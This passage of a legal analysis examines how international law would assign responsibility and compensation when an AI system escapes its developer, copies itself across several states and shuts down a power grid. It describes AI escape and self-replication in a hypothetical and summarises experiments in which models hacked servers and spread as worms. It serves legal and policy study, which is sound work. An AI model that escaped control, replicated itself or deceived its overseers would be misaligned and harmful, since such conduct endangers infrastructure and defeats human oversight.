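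French courts already compensate people for lost chances, and the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, allow compensation in proportion to the chance's probability. The European Court of Human Rights has taken account of the "loss of real opportunities" in cases such as *Pélissier and Sassi v. France* (1999), where a court had convicted two defendants of a charge they had no fair opportunity to answer. English courts are more hesitant. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had delayed a patient's cancer treatment and cut his chance of long-term recovery from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation by three votes to two because he would probably not have recovered even with prompt treatment.

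Lost chance has drawbacks for V. A state that can prove causation with 67% probability would do better under the ordinary rule. V could ask for full compensation and offer the lost chance as a fallback, but A would object that this makes respondents overpay, because they would pay in full when causation is probable and pay a share when it isn't. Judges would also have to defend a particular percentage, even though experts may disagree about whether oversight would have cut the risk by a third or two thirds. And full reparation, the basic rule since *Chorzów*, is hard to reconcile with paying a third of a loss that A may have caused entirely or not at all.

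The Court's 2007 reasoning on compensation did not discuss lost chances. In 2022 it awarded global sums, which shows that it can accept rough figures, but the uncertainty there was about the extent of damage. V should plead the lost chance in the alternative, since it has little to lose, but an international court might well refuse to be the first to apply the doctrine to a regulator's failure.

### The Commission's work on compensation

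The International Law Commission is now working on these questions. *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (Paparinskis, 2024) proposed the project and listed the distinction between factual and legal causation among the matters to examine. The Commission took up the topic in 2025 and put Paparinskis in charge. He introduced his first report on 7 July 2026 (International Law Commission, 2026), and the members debated it for a week.

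Paparinskis assumed in his proposal that the rules on reparation are the same whichever obligation a state has broken. Oyarzábal (2026) argued in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation* that causation can't be separated from the obligation. He relied on the 2025 climate opinion, in which the International Court repeated that the causal standard may vary with the rule breached. This disagreement could decide V's case. If Oyarzábal's view prevails, V can argue that a duty to reduce risk needs a causal test that gives weight to lost prospects. On Paparinskis's assumption, V would probably face the same test as a state complaining of an unlawful arrest.

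Oyarzábal also compared the words tribunals use. The International Court asks for a direct and certain link, while investment tribunals have variously used "foreseeability", "proximate cause" and a "sufficient causal link". The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission concluded in 2007 that the choice of words often makes no difference to the result. Oyarzábal suggested that the International Law Commission work out how the factors relate to each other, when each one governs and how firmly a claimant must prove it. That would help V more than a new phrase would, but the work is at an early stage. *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026), the Commission's guide to the project, describes a first report devoted mostly to the project's scope, the existing law and the questions still to be examined.

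### The system's own choices

Even if proper oversight would have prevented the escape, A will argue that the system's own choices broke the chain of causation between the poor oversight and the harm. Nobody told the copies to attack V's grid, and they did so after thousands of decisions that no human made. A will compare those decisions to the free and deliberate act of a third person, which can break the chain in many domestic legal systems.

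V answers that the duty was supposed to address exactly the risk of such choices. States supervise AI developers partly because their systems may act in ways that nobody intended, so the regulator can hardly treat such an act as an outside event. According to Oyarzábal, the Commission's 2001 commentary already considers whether the harm fell within the "ambit and purpose" of the rule breached. The blackout meets that test much more clearly than the lucky delay from the missing inspection.

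The English case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) raised a similar question about human beings. In 1962 seven boys from an institution for young offenders escaped from an island where they were working, while the officers in charge were in bed, and damaged a yacht. The government argued that it was not responsible for what the boys had chosen to do. The House of Lords held that it could be liable, since escaping boys were very likely to take a boat and damage others. International courts have reasoned similarly. Albania had to pay for damage from mines that somebody had deliberately laid in the Corfu Channel, and Uganda had to pay for deliberate killings by armed groups in Ituri. It would therefore be odd to excuse a state because the harm resulted from an AI system's decisions.

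V should still have to show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that the exact way it happened was. If pre-release tests showed that the system looked for ways into industrial control software, V could easily show this for an attack on a power grid. If the system had only ever copied itself and stolen computing time, A could argue that a blackout was a different kind of danger. V would reply that a program that takes over other people's computers may well break something important, even by accident.

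A has a better argument if people interfered. Criminals in B might find a copy in May, retrain it and direct it at V's grid. Marques thinks well-known forms of manipulation, such as corrupting a system's training data, are foreseeable, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented ones might break the chain of causation. He is writing about states that use AI in their own cyber operations, and a state that merely supervises a company has less control over what happens next. But if A allowed a powerful hacking system to escape, it should have expected somebody to find and use it. The chain would look much weaker if the criminals had replaced most of the system's capabilities, because they might instead have built an equally effective weapon from a model that anyone can download.

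## Harm with many states, companies and copies involved

State V can blame three states for its blackout, and each can blame the other two. Suppose that 100 copies of the system attacked V's grid in June, 60 running in State B and 40 in State C, and that any 30 would have been enough to shut the grid down. Suppose also that both governments had known about the copies for some time and could have switched them off, but did nothing.

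B can argue that its failure made no difference, because C's 40 copies would have caused the blackout even if B had switched off its 60. C can say the same about B's 60. Both are right, so neither state's failure counts as a cause under the but-for test, even though V's lights would have stayed on if both had acted. Lawyers call it overdetermination when two or more causes were each enough to produce the same harm.

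The result changes if the attack needed more copies.

| Copies needed for a blackout | If only B had acted (40 copies left) | If only C had acted (60 copies left) | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Blackout | Blackout | Neither state |
| 50 | No blackout | Blackout | B |
| 70 | No blackout | No blackout | Both states |

Each government behaves the same way in every row. In the first row they escape liability only because the system had more copies than it needed, so a more overwhelming attack gives them a better defence. A Minnesota court rejected a similar result in 1920, after a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. It held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material part of the cause, even if the other fire would have done the same damage.

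### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a more exact test, which the American scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. Under this test, a factor is a cause of harm if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm.

To apply this test to B, V lists B's 60 copies, the flaw in the grid's software and whatever else the attack needed, but leaves out C's copies. Those conditions were enough for a blackout, but would not have been without B's copies, so B's failure to switch off its copies was a cause. V can then do the same for C, leaving out B's copies. The test also covers the second row of the table, where C's 40 copies were too few on their own. Adding ten of B's copies makes 50, which is enough for a blackout, and those ten would have achieved nothing without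 C's 40.

Unfortunately, the test also counts almost everyone else involved as a cause. If State D had hosted a single copy, D would also be a cause, because its copy and 29 of B's make a sufficient set of 30. The test establishes whether a state contributed, not how much, so a court using it would need another rule to keep D from being held liable for the whole blackout.

V would first have to persuade the court to use the test. International law prescribes no specific test of causation, as Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020) observe in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, a set of principles that six international lawyers drafted with advice from judges and practitioners. V could therefore propose this test, though B could oppose it.

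### The escape behind every copy

State A cannot use B's argument. If the developer had kept control of the system in March, there would have been no copies in B or C in April, so the loss of control is a but-for cause of all 100. (V still has to connect A's own neglect with the loss of control.)

One of A's two possible answers is that the developer had already published the model's weights, so anyone could have started the same system. A needs evidence that somebody would have, not just could have, started it and then lost control of it or deliberately set it loose, and that it would have reached V's grid by June.

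A's other answer is that a different system would have done the same damage. Suppose a developer in State E had lost control of a similar system, which was a week away from shutting down V's grid when A's system did so. Under the but-for test, A might then not have caused a blackout in June. A would still be a cause under the necessary-element test, because that test counts only conditions that existed, and E's system never attacked. A could still argue for lower compensation, since its system only brought the blackout forward by a week. A court would want strong evidence before reducing V's compensation because of an attack that never happened. If both systems had attacked on the same day, A and E would be in the same position as B and C.

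### How realistic a hundred copies are

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, strictly defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the skills this requires and found that they could not yet manage all of them. They were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and keep them running.

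By May 2026, AI agents could break into a server and install a working copy of a model there, at least against easy targets. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A fairly small open-weight model succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. Opus copied another model's weights because it had no access to its own. In a separate demonstration, the small model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. This took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

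A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, released a self-spreading AI program into an isolated network of 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies.

Neither experiment shows that a system would spread like this unprompted. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stressed that the researchers had told the models to replicate and directed them at machines made deliberately vulnerable. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model. The roughly 700 agents that joined the July 2026 attack had not been told to attack Hugging Face, but they ran on OpenAI's computers and did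 not need to copy themselves. A hundred copies in two countries is therefore plausible, particularly as models have improved since May, but it is less certain that a system would spread this way unprompted than if it were told to.

The experiments also show that copies can be hard to count. In Guan and colleagues' network, devices too weak to run the model sent their questions to a copy on a stronger machine. If B's 60 "copies" were devices like these that all relied on a few servers in C, then C alone could have stopped all 100. C's failure would be a but-for cause of the blackout after all, and counting copies would badly overstate B's role.

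In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face because it had noticed they were publicly available there. V could not trace those files to the developer's servers, so it would need other evidence, such as the agent's instructions or access records, to prove that the escaped system had started the copy.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores models that write the code and training material for their offspring instead of copying their own files. It begins with models of at most about 1.2 million parameters, which are far less capable than a system that could attack a power grid. But if a capable system reproduced this way, its descendants would not match the developer's files, and V might have to prove their ancestry one generation at a time.

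B can also argue that acting alone was pointless because the copies it switched off would soon have been replaced. Each replication in Air and colleagues' experiments took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made one more each hour, within two hours C's 40 would have replaced the 60 that B switched off, though this assumes a supply of suitable machines and far more success than the researchers had. V should reply that B's duty extended beyond its own data centres. B could have told C and V what it had found, and the judges in Bosnia's case against Serbia recognised that several states together may prevent what one cannot.

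### One wrong or several

Article 47 of the Articles on State Responsibility applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. If A and B had jointly run a testing institute and the system had escaped from it, V could claim against either state. V's total recovery could not exceed its loss, and Article 47 does not affect any right of the state that paid to seek a contribution from the other.

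B's and C's failures are separate wrongs that led to the same damage, so Article 47 does not cover them directly. The International Law Commission's commentary compares this situation to several states polluting one river. Each state's responsibility depends on its own conduct and obligations. The commentary to Article 47 gives no formula for dividing the cost.

The commentary to Article 31 is more helpful to V. It concludes that international practice does not reduce reparation when another cause contributed to the damage, unless the victim was at fault. Subject to the limit on remote losses, a state pays in full unless part of the injury can be separated from the rest. Suppose B's copies alone shut down the grid, and C's copies joined in on the eleventh day by preventing a restart. C should then pay only for the last four days.

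The Commission thinks this reasoning applies even more strongly when the other cause is a private person or a natural event. That matters here because several companies may have made mistakes. The developer in A dismissed an alarm, a testing contractor in D connected the system to the internet, and a cloud company in B ignored a strange bill. V may be able to sue these companies in domestic courts, though it should not collect twice for the same loss. But if A's regulator also failed in its duty, A cannot reduce the compensation it owes merely by pointing to the companies.

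*Corfu Channel* is the Commission's main example. The Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947, the whole of the British claim, even though somebody else had laid the mines. The case is a weaker precedent on dividing compensation than it appears, because Albania did not take part in the compensation stage and so nobody asked the Court to give it a smaller share. Paparinskis points out that this was the only compensation the Court awarded in the twentieth century, and that the judgment offers virtually no guidance on how to calculate the amount.

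An older arbitration deals more directly with how to divide liability. In 1898 the crew of the *Zafiro*, an American naval supply ship, joined in looting British property near Manila. Other people looted it too, and nobody could say who had taken what. In 1925 the tribunal held the United States liable for all the damage, because its crew had played a substantial part and Britain could not identify the others' share. But the tribunal refused to award interest, because it accepted that others had caused a considerable part of the damage.

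### Mines from two belligerents

Judge Bruno Simma dealt with a modern version of this problem in his separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* (ICJ, 2003). Iran and Iraq had both laid mines in the Persian Gulf during their war in the 1980s. The United States complained that Iran had damaged particular ships and had made the whole Gulf more dangerous for trade protected by a 1955 treaty. The Court rejected both complaints, but Simma would have accepted the second.

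Much of the damage at issue was expense. The oil company Chevron doubled its crews' pay while they were in the Gulf and lost as much as $40,000 a day in operating costs when a tanker had to wait. Insurers charged more, and ships took longer routes to avoid the mines. Nobody could work out how much of the added cost was due to Iranian mines and how much to Iraqi ones.

Simma therefore asked how national courts treat several wrongdoers who cause one indivisible harm. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired at a quail and a third man was shot, but nobody could tell whose gun had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that he was not the cause, and held both liable when neither could. Simma found similar solutions in Canada, France, Switzerland and Germany. He concluded that he would find it "more objectionable not to hold Iran liable" than to hold it liable for all the damage.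 He thought it was enough that Iran was responsible for a significant portion of the harmful actions.

V can borrow this reasoning if nobody can tell from the logs whose copies sent the commands that shut down the grid. B and C would then each have to prove that their own copies had not sent them. In the hunters' case, nobody knows who fired the harmful shot, but in the example of the 100 copies, everyone may know exactly what each copy did, and the difficulty is that there were too many of them. The German rule Simma relied on applies only when it is impossible to determine which participant caused the damage, so V would need the necessary-element test when the facts are clear.

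The opinion is weak authority because Simma wrote only for himself and the majority did not adopt his view. Opinio Juris' *General Principles of International Law for Apportioning Responsibility* (2010) also criticizes his survey of national law for relying on an old edition of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The newer edition had already found "no majority rule" for independent wrongdoers who cause an indivisible harm. It set out five ways to divide liability, including making each wrongdoer pay only its own share. Simma may still be right that courts dislike leaving the victim with nothing, but it is much less clear that they agree on making any one wrongdoer pay for everything.

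### Uncertain science and many polluters

In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded compensation for environmental damage for the first time. Nicaragua had dug channels through a protected Costa Rican wetland, and Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million. The Court accepted that environmental damage may have several concurrent causes, and that the science linking it to a wrongful act may be uncertain. It would address each difficulty on the evidence and decide whether the causal link was sufficient, without laying down a special rule for such cases.

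Costa Rica recovered about $379,000. The Court found that Nicaragua's works had directly caused the loss of trees and some other damage, and it valued that damage as a whole because it could not be calculated precisely. It rejected other parts of the claim for lack of evidence. As with the global sums awarded against Uganda, the Court accepted a rough estimate only once causation was clear.

Climate change involves far more wrongdoers than V's blackout. In the 2025 advisory proceedings on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that a state does not escape its duty to make reparation merely because its wrong was one of several causes, but that the injured state must still establish a causal link in each case. The Court rejected some states' argument that the number of wrongdoers made causation impossible to prove, and others' argument that causation should be presumed.

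The Court asked separately whether climate change produced a particular event, such as a heatwave, and how far the resulting damage is due to a particular state. Scientists can often answer the first question. V can organise its evidence in the same way, proving first that the runaway system shut down the grid and then what each state contributed. The Court also thought it scientifically possible to work out each state's total contribution to global emissions. Cloud companies' records might similarly allow experts to count the copies in each country, but copies, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, may differ greatly in how much harm they do.

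The opinion is less definite about sharing responsibility than it first appears. It quotes the Court's 2022 judgment in the Congo's case against Uganda as support for allocating responsibility for part of an injury among several actors. The 2022 judgment said that in some situations a single actor may have to make full reparation for damage with several causes, and that in others the Court should divide the responsibility. The 2025 quotation leaves out the part about full reparation. B will quote the shorter version and V the longer one, and neither text explains how to tell the two situations apart.

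### Dividing a $6 billion loss

Suppose again that V lost $6 billion and, for now, that it claims only against B and C. A court could hold each state liable for the whole loss, divide the loss according to how much each contributed to it, or divide it according to the risk each created.

To measure risk, the court might multiply the number of copies by the number of days for which each government knowingly left them running. If B had known for 10 days before the blackout and C for 30, B left 600 copy-days of risk and C left 1,200:

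60 × 10 = 600

40 × 30 = 1,200

C would then bear two thirds of the loss, although it hosted fewer copies.

| Method | B owes | C owes |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability of each state | Up to $6 billion | Up to $6 billion |
| Shares by contribution | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Shares by risk created | $2 billion | $4 billion |

Under the first method, V could collect the money from either state, but no more than $6 billion in total. Nollkaemper and colleagues favour this approach. Their principles require each state that shares responsibility for an indivisible injury to make full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. That exception would probably protect State D, with its single copy, though the principle does not define "negligible" as a percentage. A state that has paid in full can recover from the others. Each responsible state must also ensure that the others stop, so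 B would have to press C to switch off its copies during the blackout.

Under full liability, a state's right to recover from other states may be worthless. If B pays $6 billion and C has not accepted the jurisdiction of any court, no court can order C to contribute. V would naturally sue whichever state was rich and had accepted jurisdiction, even if another state had behaved much worse. A few treaties, such as the one on damage caused by space objects, expressly make states jointly liable, but they bind only states that agreed to them. The Commission's commentary, in a compilation hosted by ILSA, an association of law students, acknowledges the fear that full reparation could be crippling for the responsible state. It relies on the existing limits on causation and remoteness, which would not help B much if a court had already decided that B caused all the harm.

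Dividing the loss by contribution looks fairer to B but can be unfair to V. If no court can reach C, V recovers only $3.6 billion, even though B's copies were enough to cause the whole blackout. The 60:40 split also has no real causal basis. It reflects only where the copies were, and removing either group alone would not have prevented the blackout. Nor is there an obvious share for A, since all 100 copies came from there. A court might assign half the loss to A and divide the rest, leaving B with $1.8 billion and C with $1.2 billion, but it could as easily defend assigning A a third or two thirds.

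Risk-based shares at least reflect how each government behaved. The House of Lords took a similar approach in *Barker v Corus* (2006), where workers had developed a fatal cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. It made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Parliament reversed the rule for that cancer within three months, because victims whose other employers had gone bankrupt would have lost most of their compensation.

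A worse problem for runaway AI systems is that the method may give states another reason not to look for copies. In the example, C owes more than B because it found its copies 20 days earlier, perhaps through better monitoring. A court could instead count from the day each state should have known, but it would then be calculating a precise percentage from a date that can only be estimated.

Full liability seems the best of the three for V's claim, and the states can argue about their shares afterwards. Somebody has to bear the risk that C never pays, and it should be B rather than V because B knowingly left 60 copies running. The commentary to Article 31 and the *Zafiro* award support this result. But the 2022 judgment leaves judges free to choose, so V should also present evidence for a 60:40 division in case they reject full liability.

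### States that are not before the court

If V sues only B, B may object that the Court cannot decide the case without C. The objection comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954), which concerned Albanian gold that German forces had taken from Rome. Italy claimed the gold as compensation because Albania had nationalised a bank in which Italy held most of the shares. The United Kingdom wanted it towards the unpaid *Corfu Channel* damages that Albania owed. To rule on Italy's claim, the Court would have had to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy. Albania had not consented to that, and its legal interests would have been "the very subject-matter of the decision", so the Court declined to decide the claim.

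V's position is closer to that of Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered together. Nauru sued Australia alone over land that phosphate mining had ruined. In 1992 the Court allowed the case to continue by nine votes to four. A ruling against Australia might have implications for the other two states, but the Court did not have to decide their responsibility first. It left open whether Australia would have to pay for all the damage or only part. The parties settled in 1993 for 107 million Australian dollars, of which New Zealand and the United Kingdom each contributed 12 million.

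Simma likewise dismissed the possible objection that Iraq was an indispensable party in *Oil Platforms*, according to a summary by the SHARES Project (2012), an Amsterdam research programme on shared responsibility. The 2025 climate opinion also supports V because it accepts that an injured state may invoke one state's responsibility without invoking that of every other state involved.

V's choice of claim can still prevent the Court from deciding the case. If V claims that B failed to switch off the copies on B's territory, the Court can judge B's conduct without ruling on A's. But if V claims that B helped A breach its obligations, the Court must first find that A breached them, which it cannot do in A's absence.

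How much the judges must find about C also depends on how liability is shared. Full liability requires no finding about C's conduct. A division by copies requires the judges to count C's copies, but not to decide whether C did anything wrong. Under the risk-based method, they would have to determine when C's government learned of the copies and how long it did nothing, which is most of what a judgment against C would require. B would therefore have difficulty asking for the risk-based method while also objecting that C is not there to defend itself.

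### When the victim was careless too

All three respondents will look for mistakes by V. Article 39 requires reparation to take account of any wilful or negligent act or omission that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by any person or entity for whom it seeks reparation. V therefore cannot avoid the issue by saying that a private company runs the grid, at least when it claims for that company's losses.

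According to the Commission's commentary, a victim's mistake affects compensation only if it shows a lack of due care for the victim's own property or rights, and the effect depends on how much the mistake contributed to the damage. An investment tribunal applied this idea in 2012, when it reduced an oil company's compensation from Ecuador by 25% because the company had transferred some of its rights without the required approval. The same reduction would leave V with $4.5 billion. If the court then divided the remaining loss between B and C according to their contributions, B would owe $2.7 billion and C $1.8 billion.

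The grid company would most likely be accused of failing to repair a known flaw in its software, and timing would be important. Guan and colleagues note that a repair for the flaw behind the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 had been available for months before either attack. An electricity company that waits that long for no good reason is probably careless. But Guan and colleagues' experimental program also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that were made public only after its model's training had ended. A company that needs two weeks to test a repair before installing it on a national grid may be acting reasonably, even if an AI system can exploit the flaw within days.

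V might answer that the copies could have got in several other ways, so repairing the flaw would have made no difference. B makes essentially the same argument about C's copies. If V has persuaded the court to apply the necessary-element test to B, V can hardly object to its use on the unrepaired flaw.

Whether V did enough to limit the damage after the grid failed is a separate issue. If the operators could have restarted the grid by hand after a week and did not try, V would lose its claim for the second week before the court considered how to divide the loss from the first.

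## Rules that would lighten the burden of proof

Much of V's difficulty comes from having to prove what A's officials knew, what they should have done and what would then have happened. States could agree on rules that instead require V to prove facts that are easier to establish. They have done so for satellites and nuclear plants, and the European Union has done so for defective products.

| Rule | What V would no longer have to prove | What V would still have to prove |
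|---|---|---|
| State A pays without fault | Knowledge and inadequate measures | Origin, that the system caused the blackout, and the extent of damage |
| The developer pays without fault | Anything about A's officials | The same |
| Courts presume some facts | Fault, the causal link or both, unless the other side disproves them | Origin, damage and the facts that trigger the presumption |
| Developers must keep records | Nothing, but V would have better evidence | All five links |

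### The satellite that fell on Canada

Strict liability means that whoever caused the damage pays for it, even if they were careful. Under the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which opened for signature in 1972, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays for the launch, or has the launch take place from its territory. A government can therefore be liable for a private company's rocket, and the victim does not have to prove that any official was at fault.

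The best-known claim under the Convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor. It broke up over Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet embassy said that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor to disintegrate completely on re-entry. Under strict liability, Canada did not need to prove that the design was faulty. To do so, it would have had to find out what was wrong with the design, and the Soviet Union had the records.

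Canada still had to prove where the debris came from. In its statement of claim, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), Canada mentioned a fragment with Cyrillic lettering. It also relied on two Soviet admissions, one by a scientist at a United Nations meeting in February 1978 and one in an embassy note that May. V could not expect such simple evidence, or a state of origin so willing to admit the connection.

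Canada also had to argue causation, because it sought the cost of finding and removing the debris. It argued that the search and cleanup would have been unnecessary without the satellite, and that its claim included only reasonable costs "proximately caused" by the crash. The operations cost about C$13.97 million, of which Canada claimed C$6.04 million. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and 21% of the cost. The settlement does not state that the Soviet Union was liable, and no tribunal tested Canada's arguments.

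### Strict liability for a runaway system

A similar treaty for AI would help V most with causation. V would still have to prove that the copies shut down its grid, which it might be able to do with its own logs, but it would not have to prove that an inspection in February would have kept the system from escaping. A would gain nothing by failing to look for problems, since it would have to pay regardless of what its officials knew, but it would have a stronger reason to hide where the system came from.

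The drafters would have to decide which state corresponds to the launching state. If a developer in state A loses control of its model on a contractor's machines in state D, the treaty could make both states liable. The space convention does this for joint launches and lets the victim claim full compensation from either state. It would be much harder to justify making A liable indefinitely for an open-weight model that strangers abroad have modified.

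V would not want to copy every part of the Convention. It defines damage as death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, so V might recover nothing for factories that stood idle. If negotiations fail for a year, either state can demand a three-member claims commission, but the commission's award is only a recommendation unless both states have agreed to be bound. Other parts would suit V. A victim's carelessness reduces compensation only if it amounts to gross negligence, and a grid company that took two weeks to test a repair could probably deny that. The one-year time limit can run from the day the victim identifies the launching state, or reasonably should have.

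The most serious objection is that strict liability may fall on the wrong state. Suppose courts misidentify the state of origin in 10 of every 100 claims. Under present law, most of those ten states would probably win anyway, because the claimant could hardly prove that their officials knew of an escape that happened elsewhere. Under strict liability, all ten would lose, and if each claim were for $6 billion, innocent states would pay $60 billion. Anyone who wanted to harm a rival state would also gain more by planting false traces. A treaty that removed the need to prove fault should therefore keep a demanding standard of proof for origin.

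### Making the operator pay

The main nuclear liability treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, place liability on the plant's operator, which lawyers call channelling. The operator pays without proof of fault, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. An AI treaty could channel liability to the developer in the same way, so V would not have to work out whether the developer, its testing contractor or a cloud company had made the decisive mistake.

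The nuclear treaties also require operators to carry insurance or other financial security, which matters because a developer might not have $6 billion after a disaster. In return, countries usually cap the operator's liability. The 1997 amendments to the Vienna Convention set the minimum for that cap at 300 million special drawing rights (roughly $400 million), which would cover about 7% of V's loss. The treaties also generally require claims to be brought in the country where the accident happened, so V's citizens might have to sue in State A.

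A treaty of this kind would do little good if the states most likely to cause harm did not join it. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the other countries affected by the fallout. The states with the largest AI companies might also refuse to join. The companies themselves would object, especially if no insurer would cover them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents altogether if companies have no practical way to manage the risk.

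### The European Union's presumptions

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without requiring proof that they were careless. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove.

Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The International Court of Justice has no comparable rule for a state that withholds documents.

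If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes the causal link. The court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and would face excessive difficulty proving it, for instance because the technology is too complex. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so neither State V nor the grid company could use it. Claimants also cannot recover for damage to property used exclusively for business. A patient at home who was injured when a ventilator lost power might have a claim against the developer. But the developer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which would be a strong defence if the model escaped during testing. The directive also excludes open-source software developed or supplied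 outside a commercial activity.

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive where things stand with member state transposition* listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, and twelve other states as having drafts.

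The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 addressed V's problem more directly. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault led to what the AI system did, once the claimant had proved that the defendant broke a relevant duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded new liability rules and the centre-right opposed them. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the rules to cover testing and development, which would close the gap for models that escape before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

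### A presumption against State A

States could write a presumption like this into an AI treaty. If V proved that A had skipped a mandatory inspection, and that the blackout was the kind of harm inspections are meant to prevent, the court would presume that the missed inspection caused the blackout unless A proved otherwise.

The effect depends heavily on how firmly A must prove this. In the two earlier examples, the probability that neglect caused the blackout was 67% in one and 33% in the other. Suppose the court requires 75% certainty from whichever side has the burden.

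| Probability that A's neglect caused the blackout | V must prove causation | A must disprove causation |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | V loses | V wins |
| 33% | V loses | V wins, because A can reach only 67% |

In the second row, A pays for a blackout that its neglect probably did not cause. The treaty should therefore let A rebut the presumption on the balance of probabilities. V would then win in the first row and lose in the second. The presumption would still help V when the evidence was too poor to estimate a probability.

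### Records that exist before the harm

Presumptions help when evidence is missing, but having the evidence would be better. HSF Kramer, a law firm that analysed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, expects future disputes to depend on records of which safeguards a developer had and why.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European AI Office, which has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute says the Office can demand information from companies and potentially fine them. He also says OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have reportedly received requests about their compliance.

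V needs A's officials to have heard of the March escape before June, but the Act might not cover an escape that had not yet hurt anybody, because it defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models is better on this point. Companies that sign it are expected to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and the code expressly counts a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as such a breach.

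The Act's duty to keep automatic logs covers a different group, the systems it classes as high-risk, and generally lasts at least six months. Even if the duty covered the escaped system, a company could delete its March logs in September, about three months after the blackout, which would leave V little time. The EU has also postponed the duties for standalone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

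California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls may count before anyone is hurt. The law does not require developers to keep all their logs, but if they redact the safety documents they publish, they must keep the full versions for five years.

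The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so V could not get them through a public records request. But a report in a California agency's files would be strong evidence in court of what the United States knew, because the agency is an organ of the United States under Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility.

Outside audits would give V a source of evidence besides the developer, but only if the auditors saw raw logs and kept copies. An auditor who read only the company's summaries could add little to them.

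Victims' reports can also matter. HSF Kramer notes that EU rules require essential services, among others, to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of digital products have had the same deadlines for reporting security flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). If V had similar rules, the reports would help a court decide when V's grid company should have known about the flaw in its software.

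A treaty could go further and require developers to keep raw logs for, say, five years on machines that the AI system cannot reach. Companies would reasonably worry that a central archive would attract spies, so they could keep the logs themselves and send an outside body only a hash of each day's file. The hash would expose later changes without revealing the contents. V could also complain if A had failed to enforce the duty, and a missing log is easy to prove. But winning on a procedural breach may bring no compensation, as Argentina found in *Pulp Mills*.

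### Registering agents

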